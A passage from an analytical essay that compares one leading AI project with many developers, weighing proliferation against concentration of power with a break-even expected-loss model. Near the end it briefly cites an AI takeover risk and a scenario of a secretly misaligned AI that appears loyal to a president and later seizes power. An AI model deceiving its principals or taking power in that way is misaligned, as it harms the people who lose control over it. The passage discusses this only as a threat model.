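Hadshar returned to the question in 2025, in her article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She acknowledges that a single developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse its AI. But she argues that regulation, international agreements and progress in alignment might together control the other risks without extreme concentration, so the world does not have to choose between a benevolent dictator and a catastrophe.

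Hadshar adds that the attempt to concentrate power could be dangerous even if the result were safe. If everyone expected one winner to control the future, companies and states would take greater risks to avoid losing. Some measures reduce several dangers at once. An audit for hidden aims in an AI, for instance, could reveal either a plot by its developer or a misaligned system. She concludes that it is unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

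Her reply convincingly answers the claim that dictatorship is the only alternative to disaster, but it is less convincing if superintelligence makes devastating weapons cheap, because regulation and audits would then have to stop almost every misuse.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, more clearly favours many actors. It concludes that a multipolar world "might very well turn out to be the lesser evil". It accepts that dangerous weapons could spread in such a world, which could also be unstable and fail to cooperate. But it argues that a single leading organisation would attract ruthless people and attacks from rivals, and might stop innovating.

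The essay lists seven dangers of a unipolar world and four of a multipolar one, but that doesn't show that a unipolar world is more dangerous overall. Its proposals are more useful. Specialised AI services could do most of what people want without one system that does everything. AI assistants could also help people find agreements and check that others keep them, which would make cooperation easier without a central authority. Many of these tools are at an early stage and may not be ready in time if takeoff is fast.

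A commenter added that if two superintelligences fought, humans might still decide the outcome by joining one side, even if they couldn't defeat either one on their own. That would require at least one of the superintelligences to want human help.

One reply to Bostrom uses his image of an urn to argue for faster and more open research. Suppose the urn contains ten inventions, and one of them would destroy civilization unless people had its antidote by then, which is another of the ten. If people draw one invention at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If they draw five at a time, it has a 72% chance of coming first or in the same handful. On this view, a government that slows research may delay the antidotes.

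Inventing an antidote doesn't mean people can use it in time, as the slow distribution of vaccines shows. The critic answered that something counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and effective enough to cancel the danger when both appear at the same time. This definition makes the argument consistent, but it leaves open whether every dangerous invention has such an antidote.

The critic also thinks a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. To stay in power, it would want better weapons than its opponents, and it might suppress useful inventions that could strengthen them. Governments also fail at much simpler tasks. For example, most countries have farm subsidies, though economists have long considered them wasteful. These are good arguments against permanent surveillance by a world government, but they are weaker against an AI project with a temporary lead and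 outside inspectors.

### Those who would stop development

Some people reject both options because they think nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. Amadori and colleagues call the belief behind this position the "extinction doctrine". Its supporters, like those of the dominance doctrine, think AI could soon become overwhelmingly powerful, but they expect its developers to lose control of it. The number of developers would then matter much less, because the AI would hold the power whoever built it.

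Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want an international agreement to halt development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

A halt would avoid much of the trade-off between the two risks. Nobody would gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, and terrorists would not get more capable AI than they already have. But somebody would have to find and stop secret projects, which is why the reader who wanted fewer attempts at AGI considered even a democratically run ban a form of central control. Still, inspectors who can close a data centre have far less power than the sole owner of a superintelligence.

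The greater difficulty is getting every capable country to agree to a ban and keep its word as better methods make secret projects cheaper. A ban would also deprive people of the benefits of more advanced AI, perhaps including new medicines. That loss seems small to someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but very large to someone who puts the chance at 1%. If the ban ended, governments would again have to choose between one leader and many, though they might have better safety methods by then.

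### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute comes down to five factual questions.

| Question | Answer that favours fewer projects | Answer that favours more projects |
|---|---|---|
| Can one dangerous AI overwhelm several safe ones? | Yes, because attack is easier than defence | No, because the safe ones can contain it |
| Can several projects protect their weights? | No, the weakest will lose them | Yes, with government help |
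| How would China respond to an American merger? | It would fall further behind | It would speed up and steal more |
| Can a government regulate competing companies in time? | No | Yes |
| Would limits on a single project hold? | Yes, if others share control of it | No, it could ignore them |

Some of these questions are easier to investigate than others. For instance, security experts can test how well several companies protect their model weights, but nobody can test whether a superintelligent monopoly would respect its limits until one exists.

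People also disagree about what they most want to avoid, so two people could agree on every probability and still choose differently. One reader of the 2024 note would rather have almost any human group in charge than lose control to AI. Davidson and Hadshar replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The supporter of a monopoly is reassured if everyone has a comfortable life, but Hadshar also values political equality and variety.

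These verdicts are less independent than they may seem, because many come from the same small community. Hadshar co-wrote the 2024 comparison, wrote the 80,000 Hours article, and worked with MacAskill on a companion to his 2026 note. MacAskill, Ord and Cotton-Barratt all commented on drafts of the 2024 comparison. Bostrom thanked Hadshar, Ord and Cotton-Barratt for help with his 2019 paper. Most of the objections come from readers of two online forums that this community uses. The analysts and their critics disagree about much, but most take seriously the idea that AI could soon give someone overwhelming power.

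Many experts don't share the assumption that AI will let someone dominate the world. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone that power. If they are right, governments will still have to deal with misuse and very rich companies, but they won't have to accept a single all-powerful leader to prevent proliferation.

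Economists and political scientists have studied parts of the problem, such as racing and deterrence. Political scientists have also long debated whether it is safer for few or many states to have a dangerous technology. In 1981 Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely, because each new nuclear state would be dangerous to attack. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces make mistakes and that some new nuclear states might have weak civilian control of the military. Waltz's argument depends on governments fearing retaliation, so it might support several states having powerful AI, but not publishing the weights for anyone to use.

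## Weighing the two risks with numbers

Anyone choosing between one AI leader and many developers has to compare how likely each danger is in each case and how bad it would be. In their Forethought comparison of one American project with several, Davidson and Hadshar said they hadn't modelled the trade-off. A simple model needs only a few lines of arithmetic. It doesn't supply the probabilities, but it shows which ones could change the answer.

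### The break-even rule

Suppose a proliferation catastrophe has a probability of p₁ with one leader and pₘ with many developers. Harmful concentration of power has a probability of c₁ with one leader and cₘ with many. Let P be the loss from the catastrophe and C the loss from the concentration. To find the expected loss in each case, multiply each probability by its loss and add the results:

- Many developers: pₘP + cₘC
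- One leader: p₁P + c₁C

One leader is better if p₁P + c₁C is the smaller total. Rearranging the terms gives the break-even rule:

(pₘ − p₁) × P > (c₁ − cₘ) × C

A single leader is therefore preferable when the fall in proliferation risk times its loss exceeds the rise in concentration risk times its loss.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so let r = C/P. If a single leader raises the risk of concentration, it is still the better choice when

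r < (pₘ − p₁) / (c₁ − cₘ)

People can find their own r by deciding the highest chance of the catastrophe they would accept to avoid a dictatorship that was otherwise certain. If that chance is 40%, their r is 0.4.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing power would be concentrated isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, and that a full account also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. A 20% risk of harmful concentration might therefore come from a 50% chance that someone gains unchecked power and a 40% chance that this person then does serious and lasting harm.

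### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose having one leader instead of many developers cuts the risk of a proliferation catastrophe from 10% to 2% and raises the risk of harmful concentration from 5% to 20%. Proliferation risk falls by 8 percentage points and concentration risk rises by 15, so a single leader is better only if r, the harm from concentration divided by the harm from a proliferation catastrophe, is less than 8/15, or about 0.53.

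If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and r is 0.4, harmful concentration counts as a loss of 40. The expected loss is 10 + 2 = 12 with many developers and 2 + 8 = 10 with one leader, so having one leader is better. If r is 0.8, the expected loss is 14 with many developers and 18 with one leader, so having many developers is better.

### Adding AI takeover

A lead could also change the risk that AI systems take control themselves. Suppose this risk is 10% with many developers and that a takeover would be as bad as the proliferation catastrophe.

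If the leader uses its extra time for safety work, the takeover risk might fall to 6%. The single leader then prevents 8 points of proliferation risk and 4 points of takeover risk, so the break-even value of r rises to 12/15, or 0.8. If the leader hurries anyway and no rival can find its mistakes, the takeover risk might rise to 14%. The net benefit is then only 4 points, and the break-even value falls to 4/15, or about 0.27. Someone whose r is 0.4 would therefore favor a single leader in the first case but not in the second. If the takeover risk rose by 8 points or more, a single leader would have no advantage at any positive r.

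Many competing AIs could leave people just as powerless as one dominant AI could. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power over what humans do.

### Which changes flip the answer

The next table returns to the two original risks. The last column gives the better choice for someone whose r is 0.4.

| Case | Proliferation risk, many → one | Concentration risk, many → one | One leader is better if r is below | Better choice at r = 0.4 |
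|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% → 2% | 5% → 20% | 0.53 | One leader |
| Effective defence | 3% → 0.6% | 5% → 20% | 0.16 | Many developers |
| Coalition as leader | 10% → 3% | 5% → 10% | 1.4 | One leader |
| Lead lasts only months | 10% → 8% | 5% → 12% | 0.29 | Many developers |

Effective defence reverses the answer because it leaves little proliferation risk for a monopoly to prevent. The table assumes that defences cut both proliferation figures by 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some support for a cut of that size. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but at 0.4% with safeguards. These included closed model weights, measures to stop users getting round a model's restrictions, and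 screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Several competing companies could adopt all of these safeguards, provided they did not release their model weights.

A coalition strengthens the case for one leader because several governments would have to cooperate to abuse their power. The table allows for some extra leaks but leaves out the possibility that shared rule would also be less harmful, which Davidson suggested in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He thought even ten rulers would be better than one, because they would hold more varied moral views and have to compromise.

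A lead of only a few months gives someone time to seize power but doesn't keep the technology from others for long. Whether one leader is still better than many depends on how much those months add to concentration risk. If that risk rose to 8% instead of 12%, the break-even value of r would be 0.67, and one leader would again be better at an r of 0.4.

Someone whose r is 0.1 would choose one leader in every row, and someone whose r is 2 would always choose many developers. The disputed facts in the table can change the choice only for people whose r is between those values.

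### What published forecasts can supply

The broadest set of estimates comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could revise their answers after seeing what others had said. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Source of harm | Existing practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
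|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

These figures can't go straight into the break-even rule. The rule requires separate estimates of the risk with one leader and the risk with many, and respondents weren't asked about the two cases separately. In the survey, "power centralization" also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is much broader than unchecked rule.

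The surveyed experts expected precautions to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points and the risk from power centralization by 7. If they are right, governments can reduce both risks together. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute study put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3% and 14%. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

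GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgements to estimate the risk from a lone attacker. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan a serious attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

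An epidemic of that size would be terrible, but it would kill less than 0.02% of the world's population. Anyone who uses these probabilities in the rule also has to use the loss from such an epidemic. If P is 1.4 million deaths and C is permanent dictatorship over a large part of humanity, many people would put r far above 1.

We also can't get the rise in concentration risk from Davidson's estimates for an American coup, because they compare a future with advanced AI to one without it, rather than a future with one AI leader to one with many.

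### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each danger as a single event, but the risk from proliferation can continue every year. Suppose that risk is 1% a year with many developers and 0.2% with one leader, while having one leader raises the risk of concentrated power once, by 15 percentage points. The break-even value of r is then about 0.5 over ten years and about 2 over 50 years, so the choice of period alone can reverse the answer.

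But a constant yearly risk may be unrealistic. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-range forecasts of pandemics into yearly risks. In the specialists' forecasts, the risk from genetically engineered pandemics is nearly twice as high in 2030–2050 as in the years before, then declines. Davidson also expects the risk of a coup to peak while governments are handing work to AI. If both dangers are temporary, the comparison should cover the whole dangerous period for each.

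One disaster can also cause another. After a mass attack, a frightened public might let its government take emergency powers and keep them. If this followed 30% of proliferation catastrophes, it would add 3 percentage points to the risk of concentrated power with many developers and 0.6 points with one leader. In the worked example, the break-even value would rise from 0.53 to about 0.63. A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. On AXRP, Davidson described a president who stages a coup with AI that seems loyal but is secretly misaligned, and later loses power to it.

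The best choice may also lie between one leader and many. Suppose three well-protected developers would carry a 5% proliferation risk and an 8% concentration risk. At an r of 0.4, their expected loss is 8.2, compared with 10 for one leader and 12 for many. Of these options, three developers would have the lowest expected loss for any r between 0.25 and about 1.67. It is safest to calculate the expected loss for every realistic arrangement instead of only the two extremes.

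Trying to create a monopoly carries its own dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would respond as an American project approached superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that shifts in power between states have long been seen as a cause of war. In the worked example, success reduces the expected loss by only 2 points when r is 0.4. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves the other risks unchanged, the expected gain is 1 point. An extra 1% chance of a war as bad as the proliferation catastrophe would cancel that gain.

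Finally, people disagree about r. If the catastrophe is extinction, someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive today might give a comfortable dictatorship an r of 0.1. A total utilitarian who thinks the dictator's world has only 1% of the value the future could have had would give it 0.99. Someone who thinks a cruel dictatorship would be worse than extinction would give it an r above 1. With the probabilities in the worked example, the first would prefer one leader and the other two many developers.

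The value of r also depends on how long each disaster lasts and how far it reaches. On AXRP, Davidson tentatively ranked AI-enabled coups as more important than terrorist attacks with AI-designed germs, because he thought a germ was unlikely to kill everyone, while a dictatorship could last for a very long time. He also noted that a coup in a weak country might matter little to someone concerned only with the distant future, even though it would be a tragedy to anyone concerned with the people living there.

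### Common mistakes

It is easy to compare the best version of one arrangement with the worst version of the other. Suppose the starting figures are averages of well-run and badly run projects, which are equally likely. At an r of 0.4, the expected losses might look like this:

| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Many developers | 6.2 | 17.8 |

The difference between one project and several is only 2 points when they are run equally well. It looks much larger if a supporter of monopoly compares a well-run monopoly (4.2) with several badly run projects (17.8), or if an opponent compares a badly run monopoly (15.8) with several well-run projects (6.2). Assuming equal quality is also more realistic, since either arrangement needs a competent government. Forethought's researchers think the quality of an arrangement matters much more than the number of projects,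 as it does in this table.

Another mistake is to count the same risk twice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that proliferation raises the risk of losing control of AI, because more groups can develop advanced systems and a pause becomes harder to agree on. A careless developer's runaway AI could therefore be counted under both proliferation and takeover. If such cases made up 3 of the 10 points of proliferation risk with many developers, removing them from that total would lower the break-even value in the original example from 0.53 to 0.33. The leader's character can also be counted twice. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the chance of harmful concentration because the ruler might be kind should not lower C for the same reason.

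Guesses are easily mistaken for measurements. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. They also put "authoritarian lock-in" in the same category of harm as a million deaths, but say it might be closer to 100 million, a difference that could by itself change r by a factor of 100.

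These estimates are uncertain, so it is better to give them as ranges than as single figures. If one leader would cut proliferation risk by between 4 and 12 points and raise concentration risk by between 5 and 25, the break-even value of r could be anywhere from 0.16 to 2.4. Someone whose r is 0.1, which is below that range, can still choose one leader with some confidence. An r of 0.4 falls inside the range, so someone who holds it can't, and would learn more from a serious test of how well companies protect their model weights than from more calculation.
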